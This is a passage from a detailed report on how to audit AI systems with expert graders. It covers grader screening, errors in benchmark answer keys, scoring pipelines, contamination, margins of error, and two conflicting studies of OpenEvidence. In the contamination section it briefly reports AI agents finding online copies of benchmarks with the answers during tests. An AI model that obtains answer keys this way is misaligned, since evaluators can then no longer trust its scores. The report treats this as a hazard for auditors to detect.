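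A historian gets useful feedback on some technical skills. If she misreads a word in a charter, a colleague or a second copy may reveal the mistake. But the only feedback on her account of why a town rebelled comes from other historians, who may share her assumptions. Her confident impression that such an account "feels wrong" deserves little weight in an audit until she points to the evidence behind it.

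Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually expert at some parts of their work but not others, which they call fractionated expertise. They draw on a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that astronomers and livestock judges performed well and that stockbrokers and court judges performed poorly. He placed physicians, nurses and financial auditors in both groups. A financial auditor may be good at checking what a firm is owed but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

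People are also poor at telling which of their intuitions are skilled, so asking graders how sure they feel can't replace testing them. Graders of AI answers also get little feedback. A cardiologist may grade 500 answers without ever learning which grades were wrong, and so may not improve with practice. Graders who look things up depend less on intuition, but the physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues had little time to do that.

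### Two ways to measure expertise

Some fields have no answer key for testing experts. In *Empirical assessment of expertise*, Weiss and Shanteau (2003) propose an index that does not need one. They argue that any expert judge must respond differently to different cases and consistently to similar ones. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides a measure of discrimination between different cases by a measure of inconsistency across similar ones.

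Suppose three graders each score three answers out of 10, and later score the same answers again without being told that they are repeats. Answer 1 is dangerous, answer 2 is mediocre and answer 3 is excellent.

| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Ben | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
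| Carla | 7, 9 | 4, 6 | 1, 3 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

Ana's average scores for the three answers are 2, 5 and 8. The variance of those averages is 9, and multiplying by the two rounds of scoring gives a discrimination of 18. Her two scores for each answer differ by 2 points, a variance of 2, so her index is 18/2, or 9. Ben is as inconsistent as Ana, but his average scores for the answers barely differ. His index is 1, about what random scoring would tend to produce.

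Carla has the same index as Ana, yet she gives the dangerous answer the highest marks, perhaps because she rewards length or a confident tone. A good grader must distinguish between answers and score them consistently. The index can expose a grader who doesn't, but it can't show that a grader is right. It also fails if people remember their earlier scores, because someone who repeats them exactly has an inconsistency of zero.

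Weiss and Shanteau report two studies in which the index separated experts from non-experts. It did not do so in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, where Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly and were not related to flight experience. Without correct answers to compare the ratings with, it is hard to tell whether flying teaches pilots little about judging this kind of risk or the index failed to detect what they had learned.

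Roger Cooke's classical model does use correct answers. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane describe it as the best-known method for combining experts' judgements in a way that accounts for their measured performance. The analyst first asks seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

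With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect one true value to fall below their low figure, nine between their low and middle figures, nine between their middle and high figures, and one above their high figure. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the expert's if the stated percentages were right. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, except that anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen threshold gets no weight, however narrow their ranges.

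Here is how that works for three experts, with invented information scores and a threshold of 0.05:

- Expert A's true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1, exactly as they should. Calibration is 1 and information is 1, so the product is 1.
- Expert B's ranges are too narrow, and the values fall 3, 7, 7 and 3. Calibration is about 0.10 and information is 2, so the product is 0.2.
- Expert C's ranges are narrower still, and the values fall 5, 5, 5 and 5. Calibration is about 0.0001, so C is out, despite an information score of 3.

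When the analyst rescales the weights to add up to 100%, A gets 83% and B gets 17%.

The main criticism of performance weighting concerns the evidence that it beats a simple average. Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the two across 45 sets of expert judgements. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they scored the results on the same seed questions, and with the same measure (calibration multiplied by information), that they had used to set the weights. This favoured Cooke's method and left open whether the weights would work on new questions. Supporters have since set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting still beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, which answers much of the objection.

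The number of seed questions is a harder problem to solve. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that ten are too few to tell whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports that critics also object that experts' weights depend on which seed questions the analyst chooses.

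*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) shows how the number of seed questions affects Cooke's weights in a panel of AI models. With five seed questions per subject, the weights gave the panel an accuracy of 85.85%, slightly worse than giving each model one weight across all subjects. With fifty, accuracy rose to 87.42%, and Cooke's weights did better than the single weights. Few audits could get a panel of surgeons to answer fifty test questions in every subject, so it seems safer to use a short test to exclude clearly unsuitable graders than to calculate precise weights for the others.

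### Screening graders before an audit

A screening test for graders can combine the two methods. The organiser collects answers like those in the real audit, plants errors in some and leaves others correct, as researchers have done with manuscripts to test journal reviewers. The organiser later repeats some of the answers in a different order, after enough other material that candidates are unlikely to remember their first verdict.

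Suppose the set has 20 answers with planted errors, 20 sound ones and 10 repeats. The organiser can count how many errors each candidate caught, how many sound answers they rejected, and how often they changed their mind on the repeats. The sound answers matter because a candidate who rejects everything will catch every error. The repeats can reveal carelessness that a decent overall score might hide.

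The planted errors should resemble the ones the system makes. An invented drug name is too easy to spot. Better examples are a dose that was correct before the last guideline revision and a real case cited for a rule it overturned, like the one Magesh and colleagues found in Lexis+ AI's output. Some answers should be accurate but leave out something important, because a grader who checks only what an answer says will pass them.

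Only a specialist can plant convincing errors in the test. But if the same professor writes the errors and trains the graders, the test may measure how well the graders have absorbed the professor's opinions. Goldman's point about eclipses suggests a partial solution. The organiser can use questions that were hard when first asked but that later events have settled, such as the diagnosis from a scan when the patient later had a biopsy, or a legal question that a higher court has since decided. Candidates must not already know the outcome, and few questions in history can be settled this way.

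Even a good test with 20 errors measures a candidate's ability imprecisely. A candidate who catches 16 of them has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The organiser can confidently reject someone who caught six, but has no good grounds for preferring someone who caught 17 to someone who caught 15.

Senior people may resent being tested, though only one of the 124 participants in workshops run by Burgman and colleagues refused to let the researchers use their estimates. Going through the missed errors with candidates after the test could also make them better graders, since average accuracy improved in every workshop group after people compared their answers.

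### Does narrow specialty matter?

Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that being very good in one field gives a person little advantage in another. Skill at escaping checkmate, in their example, is unrelated to skill at detecting fraud. How narrow a field has to be is less obvious. A cardiologist and a neurologist went to the same kind of medical school, and hiring a separate specialist for every topic would soon exhaust an auditor's budget.

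GPQA, a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, compared experts with skilled people from other fields. People who had or were pursuing doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in those subjects. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely. Leading AI models have since outscored both groups.

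The gap between experts and outsiders on GPQA was partly deliberate, because Rein and colleagues paid question writers bonuses when fellow experts answered correctly and outsiders didn't. GPQA therefore shows how wide the gap can be, but it is weak evidence of the gap's usual size. In the study by Harris and colleagues, lay people did well with a search engine, which shows how narrow the gap can be when the answer is in a document. Both studies had people answer questions, which is harder than checking an answer against an answer key.

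In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), physicians and six AI models worked through nine clinical cases by questioning a simulated patient, and 37 other physicians scored and ranked the results. Evaluators who specialised in a case's field gave slightly lower scores than the others on all seven criteria, including diagnostic accuracy and soundness of reasoning, but none of the differences was statistically significant. HealthBench's data on its physicians also show no clear effect of specialty.

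Xu and colleagues' study doesn't show that any doctor is qualified to audit an AI system's medical answers. The largest difference between specialists' and non-specialists' scores, on whether the treatment plan was comprehensive, was sizeable and fell just short of statistical significance, so a larger study might well confirm it. The evaluators could also see reference answers while scoring, which gave the non-specialists much of the knowledge they would otherwise have lacked. And because a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, the comparison can't show which group judged better.

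In the same study, specialty and seniority had a much clearer effect on how well physicians analyzed the cases. Senior specialists' analyses ranked just below those of the best AI models, junior specialists' ranked in the middle, and those of physicians working outside their specialty ranked last of the three groups, below nearly every model's. Without a reference answer, physicians in that last group would have had to grade using the same knowledge that proved inadequate when they analyzed the cases.

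Google has used both specialists and primary-care doctors to grade AMIE, its experimental system for consulting with patients. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), specialist physicians judged how AMIE and 21 primary-care doctors managed patients, played by actors, over three visits by text chat. The 100 scenarios covered five specialties. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 20 primary-care doctors did the grading. AMIE did at least as well overall as the human doctors on clinical quality in both studies, but the studies also used different tasks and versions of AMIE, so comparing them can't show how the choice of graders affected the results.

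There are reasonable arguments for the later choice. The scenarios resembled ordinary remote consultations, for which a primary-care doctor is arguably the specialist. A neurologist may know more about tremors but see few patients whose problem could belong to any field of medicine. Nagda and colleagues also gave their graders general criteria and a 20-point rubric for each scenario, and the scenario packs specified the correct diagnosis and plausible alternatives, so much of the expert judgement had gone into the materials before grading began. But primary-care doctors had checked those materials too, so if they and the graders shared a blind spot about a rarer condition, none of the clinicians involved was well placed to notice.

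## What domain specialists and machine-learning specialists each catch

A panel of only doctors or only programmers has gaps in its expertise that go beyond a single medical condition, and several well-documented mistakes show where those gaps are.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam from questions by nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists. A question could go forward only if several leading AI models failed it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, the models failed about 13,000 questions, and 2,500 entered the public set after human review.

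This filter lets through questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so the question appears to be hard. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key. Nearly all of those 2,100 would pass the filter and make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

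*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the organisers' audits of the exam. Students from leading American universities worked through samples of 200 questions, and the organisers passed disputed answers between the students and the question's author until everyone agreed. They put the final rate of expert disagreement with the answer key at 15.4%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. The two rates are compatible, since a sample of 200 gives the overall figure a margin of about 5 points either way.

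FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for scientists, got a higher figure. It used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published research, and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Only a few atoms of this synthetic element have ever existed, and chemists expect it to be a solid.

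Most of the gap seems to come from how many reviewers must disagree with an answer before it counts as wrong. Phan and colleagues calculate that their 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough. They prefer several reviewers because one of them sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that proved the answer right. They add that some answers rest on contributors' laboratory experience, which a literature search can miss. That is a fair defence of some questions, but an outside auditor has no good way to check an unpublished answer.

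Later reviewers have found similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) used 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam with outside experts, AI models and their own reviewers. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain, noting what kind of specialist might settle each one. Some of the revisions fixed formatting or faulty explanations rather than wrong answers.

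Models scored roughly 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the Qwen model in their main results gained about as much as the other models.

### Claims that need a specialist's eye

In May 2024, Google introduced a family of medical models called Med-Gemini. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), one of the papers that presented them, included a brain scan on which the system had spotted damage that a radiologist missed. The system called the damage an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", but there is no body part called the "basilar ganglia". The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help control movement, while the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem, and doctors treat strokes in the two very differently.

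Bryan Moore, a neurologist and AI researcher, noticed the mistake. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals had reviewed it before publication. Google did not explain how they had all missed the error. A reader who expects the word "basal" can easily skip over two extra letters, so a specialist may not catch such an error unless they are looking for mistakes.

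Google first changed the word in its blog post without saying so, then restored it after Moore complained publicly. The caption in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) now describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data. If that is right, the error will recur, and a machine-learning specialist could measure how often, but a clinician would still have to judge how dangerous it is. Google says the meaning of the report is unchanged, while Maulin Shah, the chief medical information officer of a large American hospital system, told The Verge that such errors are "super dangerous".

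Chemists raised more fundamental objections to the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. In 2023 its creators reported that it had made about 40 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software identified each product from the way it scattered X-rays. The software used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of a crystal until the calculated X-ray pattern matches the measured one.

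Leeman and colleagues, who included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the patterns in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They considered the automated refinement unreliable and pointed out that each element had its own positions in the predicted compounds, whereas different elements often share positions at random in real crystals. A compound that looks new in a database of predictions may therefore be a known, disordered one.

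The A-Lab's creators published a correction in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), it upholds 36 of the 40 reported successes, lists four as inconclusive, and limits the claim of novelty to materials that were new to the prediction platform. Chemists may have known such materials for decades, so this claim is much narrower than the original. The creators and their critics apparently still disagree about most of the identifications. A machine-learning specialist could have confirmed that the robots worked and that the success rate was calculated correctly without noticing the problems with identification or novelty.

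Sometimes a domain specialist catches an error by knowing what a word means. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers, and Weil deleted the post.

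Finding those papers was useful, and AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. But to find the mistake in Weil's post, someone had to ask Bloom, because the proofs were sound and checking them would not have exposed it.

Specialists can also see when a system has reached the right answer by the wrong method. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), annotators with PhDs labelled 300 solutions by leading models. They judged that 46% of the mathematics solutions and 33% of the chemistry solutions relied on a shortcut. A program that only compares the final answer with the answer key would give full marks to any of these that had the correct answer.

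### Faults in how the test was run

A doctor who tests a system with only one question may misjudge how reliable it is, because the answer can depend on the wording. Machine-learning specialists routinely test several wordings. The Verge reports that Judy Gichoya, who teaches radiology and informatics at Emory University, showed Google's MedGemma model an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. MedGemma diagnosed the problem when her question included the patient's age and sex, but described a normal chest when she asked only what it saw in the X-ray.

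Settings that users never see can matter even more. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and varied the settings. The software for one benchmark, RedSage-Bench, cut off every answer at the first line break. This didn't affect models that reply with a single letter, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so it was cut off before it gave an answer and the software recorded an empty reply. When the researchers let it finish and removed the reasoning before scoring, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points. A security expert could have read every question and reference answer without finding the cause of the low score.

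Automatic scoring produced further errors. A program has to find the answer within each reply, and for one model, the choice of program changed the score by almost 80 points. The median change among the affected models was only 1.3 points, so a trial run on two or three models might not reveal the problem. Two pairs of similar tests also ranked the models differently, largely because their rules on partial credit and alternative names differed. Hacking groups often go by several names, so a programmer needs a security specialist to say which names refer to the same group.

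Berriche and colleagues then applied one set of rules to all eight benchmarks. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

### Questions the system has already seen

A model trained on the test questions may reproduce the answers instead of working them out. Machine-learning specialists call this contamination. The *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam separately lists models released after the questions became public, because their developers had access to the questions. The exam's organisers also keep a private set of questions for comparison, as Wu and colleagues did.

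Auditors can write new questions to estimate how much seeing the test questions in training raised a model's score. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models did about as well on both sets.

A system with web search can find the answers during the test. Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested AI agents on three benchmarks in 2025. On about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark online with the answers. An auditor who gives a system web access should therefore read the search logs as well as the answers.

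Domain specialists can recognise contamination that a text search would miss. In 2026, Mikkel Juelsholt reported that MatterGen, Microsoft's system for proposing new materials, had proposed a compound from its own training data. The training data described the compound as a disordered crystal, while MatterGen proposed it as an ordered one, so the two could look like different materials.

Clinicians' doubts about an answer key can also be a reason to check for contamination. Corrado and Barral write that expert clinicians judged 7.4% of MedQA questions unfit for use because they lacked key information or had several plausible interpretations. OpenEvidence's Darwin model got a perfect score, so unless OpenEvidence left those questions out, Darwin must have matched the key on all of them. It may have guessed what the examiners wanted, but medical knowledge alone doesn't fully explain the score,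 and a machine-learning specialist would want to rule out memorisation.

### Samples that are too small

If a system answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points, so the system's accuracy on all questions of this kind could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. Another system that gets 86 right has a margin of about 7 points and a range of 79% to 93%.

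Two ranges can overlap even when the difference is real, so a statistician would test the difference itself:

- If each system answered its own 100 questions, the 4-point lead has a margin of about 9 points, and the rival could easily be the better system.
- If both answered the same 100 questions, only those on which one was right and the other wrong can separate them. The best case for the leader is that it got all of the rival's 86 right and four more besides. Even then, two equally good systems would produce a four-to-nil split, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

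The auditor can't tell the systems apart in either case. If each system answered a separate set of questions, the auditor would need a little over 1,000 questions per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If the 100 questions include ten on each of ten guidelines, a system that misapplies one guideline may get several of its ten questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 between results on the same guideline, the 6-point margin grows to almost 10. A statistician can adjust for this, but may need a clinician to point out that ten differently worded questions depend on one guideline.

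The margin of error also doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key. The *Nature* paper gives GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam as 25.3%, plus or minus 1.7 points. The corrections by Zhai and colleagues changed the scores of newer models by several times that margin. Adding more questions of the same quality would have narrowed the margin without correcting the mistakes.

Many benchmark makers don't calculate margins of error at all. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About 27% relied on convenience samples, such as questions from existing exams, which can bias the result. For instance, an exam taken without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good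 score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

Machine-learning researchers wrote most of those papers, so a panel can't assume that someone who builds AI systems also knows statistics. It may need to recruit a statistician separately. Some medical journals do this for peer review, and one randomised trial found measurable benefits.

### Using statistics to find faulty questions

Specialists need a long time to check thousands of reference answers. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to show them where to look first. A model's performance is usually summarised as its average score. They prove that if this average captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability, models with higher averages should tend to do better on each question, and results on any two questions should tend to rise and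 fall together. A question that breaks this pattern is suspect. If its reference answer is wrong, for example, the stronger models may answer correctly and lose the mark.

Suppose six models have overall scores of 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40. On an ordinary question, the top four are marked correct and the bottom two wrong, so the correlation between results on that question and overall scores is 0.83. If only the bottom two are marked correct, the correlation is −0.83, and an expert should look at that question early.

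Truong and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Their statistics found the invalid questions faster than simpler methods, such as looking for the questions models disagreed on most, but no single statistic found them all. They then applied the method to nine benchmarks, including one of medical exam questions. In the best case, experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions had flaws.

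Correcting a few questions can change how models rank. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised. The best models answer nearly all of the valid questions correctly, so the faulty ones account for much of the difference between their scores. In the main results by Zhai and colleagues, where no model came close to a perfect score, the corrections raised every score but left the ranking almost unchanged. An auditor comparing systems that all score above 90% therefore has particular reason to check the answer key.

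In a test that is mostly about criminal law, the method may flag a sound question on tax because the question draws on a different skill. Like the flags that Gaben and colleagues used, the method also misses mistakes in the answer key that the models make too.

Cruder signals also produce many false alarms. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key, and an automated checker with web search examined 998 of them. It found 238 wrong labels and 653 false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school statistics exam. The other questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models couldn't see.

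Someone with subject knowledge therefore has to make the decision, and has to check more than the flagged questions. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a thorough version of this process. Automated checks flagged suspect problems, and an expert decided whether to repair, regenerate or remove each one. An expert also reworked the calculation for every problem the team accepted, and read all 436 textbook problems in their final form. Such a review would hardly be feasible for the 30,000 questions in RedSage-Bench.

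### Two readings of the same answer

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, compared what the two kinds of specialist notice. Three scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience worked with a language model developer and a researcher in human-computer interaction. They examined 68 of an AI system's answers to questions about scientific papers, including the scientists' own papers.

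One question was about how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist also called it incomplete, but identified a chronological error as well. The answer had skipped the main initial test, which taught the engineers most of what they needed to improve the array. The developer could tell that something was missing but not what, and such a general complaint is hard to use for scoring or correcting an answer.

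The team grouped the errors into 20 patterns and then watched ten other scientists judge answers about their own papers. Without help, these scientists noticed factual errors and omissions, but they tended to overlook subtle fabrications and faulty citations until they saw the list of patterns. A list of the ways language models fail therefore helped even scientists who had written the papers in question, and it is hard to imagine readers better qualified to judge the answers.

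The study had ten scientists and no comparison group, so a second look without the list might have helped as much. It also involved only one developer. But a checklist takes little effort, and people who know the typical failures of language models are well placed to help write one.

### Dividing the work

The person who leads a step should have the final say on it, and the other specialist should see enough of the work to object.

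| Step | Who leads | Domain specialist's part | Machine-learning specialist's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Both | Say what words such as "new" or "open" mean in the field | Say what evidence could refute the claim |
| Draw the sample | Both | Judge whether the questions are typical, and which ones depend on the same knowledge | Calculate how many are needed, and check for contamination |
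| Obtain the answers | Machine-learning specialist | Supply wordings that practitioners would use | Choose and record the settings, and vary the wording |
| Fix the standard | Domain specialist | Write and verify the reference answers or rubric | Flag questions with suspicious results |
| Grade | Domain specialist | Judge the answers, and the reasoning where it matters | Hide which system wrote each answer, and test any scoring software |
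| Combine the grades | Both | Decide how serious each kind of error is | Turn those decisions into a formula, and show how much the result depends on them |
| Report the result | Both | Check that the wording doesn't go beyond what the field would accept | Give the margins, dates and settings |

Even where one specialist leads, the other needs access to the raw data. If a security expert had looked at ten of Qwen3.6's recorded replies on RedSage-Bench, they would have seen that the replies were blank, even without knowing anything about stop settings. A chemist needs the A-Lab's X-ray patterns because a table of successes and failures doesn't show the poor fits.

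The domain specialist and the machine-learning specialist both need to sign off on the final wording, because several of these mistakes were in how people described a result. GPT-5's proofs were correct, and the A-Lab's creators still stand by most of their compounds, but calling the problems "unsolved" and the compounds "new" overstated the results.

People with both kinds of training are especially useful. Moore is a neurologist who studies AI, and Gichoya works in both radiology and informatics. Someone like them could chair a panel, but the panel would still need a statistician to work out the margins and practising specialists to do most of the grading.

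## How the choice of questions and grading format changes the verdict

General-purpose models beat OpenEvidence in the NYU Langone study of June 2026 but lost to it in the study by Feng and colleagues. Physicians graded the answers blind in both, so a hospital choosing between the results would have had to compare the questions, the scoring and who ran each study rather than the graders' credentials.

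### The NYU Langone study

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a similar tool from Wolters Kluwer, with three general models on 1,000 questions from MedQA and HealthBench. The study initially had no physician graders.

The *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* released with the final paper contains two referees' comments on this version. One objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model had done all the HealthBench grading, and another OpenAI model had ranked among the best. The general models might also have seen both benchmarks in training. The team had also typed its questions into the clinical tools' websites but sent them to the general models through a programming interface, so hidden settings could have affected the answers.

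The team responded by adding a third test, based on 100 anonymised queries that clinicians had sent to NYU Langone's private version of GPT. The queries had never been public. Twelve US physicians graded the answers of six systems, including Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with its search results. Three randomly chosen physicians graded each answer, giving 1,800 gradings. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4, using a written description of each score. A safety score of 1 meant the answer was dangerous or missed critical warning signs.

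Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54, Claude 3.52, Google's AI Overview 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. Each of the 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The team replaced the single AI grader for HealthBench with three from different companies. The referee considered this only a partial remedy and wanted the physicians' grading to be the main evidence, and the team agreed.

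Even within this study, the gap between OpenEvidence and the other models depended on the test. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, a news report on the published results, reports that OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on MedQA, 0.6 points behind Claude, or three questions out of 500. On HealthBench, it was 14 points behind Claude and 25 behind GPT.

The physicians gave OpenEvidence its lowest average score, 2.84, on clarity. If the overall score is a simple average of the four criteria, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. The team concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was "communication, not knowledge".

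That seems too generous to OpenEvidence. When the referee asked for an analysis of errors, the team sorted the notes that graders had left on low-scoring answers. The notes on OpenEvidence included 13 complaints about disorganised answers and only four about factual errors. But they also included 12 about missing safety-critical information, compared with four each for GPT and Claude. The notes were optional and the team devised the categories afterwards, so the counts are only a rough guide.

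### The Real-POCQi study

OpenEvidence approached Feng's group about another comparison three days after the NYU paper came out, according to Palmer (2026) in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* OpenEvidence sent the first survey emails the next day, and the researchers posted their results less than two weeks later.

The question set is called Real-POCQi, short for "real-world point-of-care queries". A language model first reworded each question slightly to protect users' privacy. Physicians then compared two answers side by side on five criteria, saying for each whether one answer was much better or somewhat better, or whether the two were about equal. They rated answers to 620 of the 3,600 questions in the sample, making 1,156 comparisons, or about two per rated question.

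On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the two about equally accurate in the rest. They preferred OpenEvidence to Gemini 3.1 Pro in 41% of comparisons and to Claude Opus 4.8 in 38%.

| | NYU Langone | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 queries to the hospital's own GPT system | 620 queries to OpenEvidence, lightly reworded |
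| Recruitment | Panel of 12 US physicians from one institution | OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 US physicians; 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation |
| Specialty matching | None known | Every question matched to the grader's specialty |
| Scoring format | Each answer scored alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared on a five-step scale |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
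| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence version | February 2026, through the website | 15 June 2026, through a programming interface |
| Who ran the grading | The NYU team | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians; outside researchers analysed the results |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.10 to 0.20 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.23 to 0.38, but 0.09 for verifiability (weighted kappa) |
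| Gradings within one step of each other | 89% to 95% | 74% to 77% |

On both chance-corrected measures, 0 means graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly. The physicians in both studies often disagreed about individual answers, so the verdicts are based on averages over many gradings.

### Which explanations the data can test

Both teams also used HealthBench and still got opposite results, so the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation. In the NYU study, three AI models graded the answers against HealthBench's rubrics, and OpenEvidence finished well behind every general model. In the other study, physicians compared pairs of answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points. The two samples of HealthBench questions differed, but the graders, the scoring format or the versions of the systems must account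 for much of the reversal.

The source of the questions probably affects the size of the gap, since OpenEvidence's lead was about ten points larger on questions from its own users. Some doctors choose a tool to suit the question, as Feng and colleagues suspected. Adam Rodman, a doctor who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

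Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask short questions and that the questions in Feng's study were far longer. But Feng and colleagues printed 20 of their questions, chosen at random, and none is longer than a sentence. The NYU team released only sample questions, so outsiders can't compare the full sets.

Changes to the general models are unlikely to explain the different results, at least for Gemini, because both teams tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It came first at NYU and lost to OpenEvidence in the other study. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June. The teams also collected its answers differently. Feng and colleagues used a programming interface because copying text from the website can spoil its layout or cut it short. If that happened at NYU, it would have lowered OpenEvidence's score for clarity. Neither team compared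 two versions of OpenEvidence or the two ways of collecting its answers.

The criteria mattered too. Feng and colleagues did not ask about clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point at NYU, and they showed every answer in the same layout. The NYU team did not assess citation quality, while source quality was OpenEvidence's strongest point in the main Real-POCQi analysis. The studies are closer on correctness than the headlines suggest. The NYU team described OpenEvidence as comparable to the other systems in correctness, and Feng and colleagues found it ahead.

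Feng and colleagues could test two further explanations:

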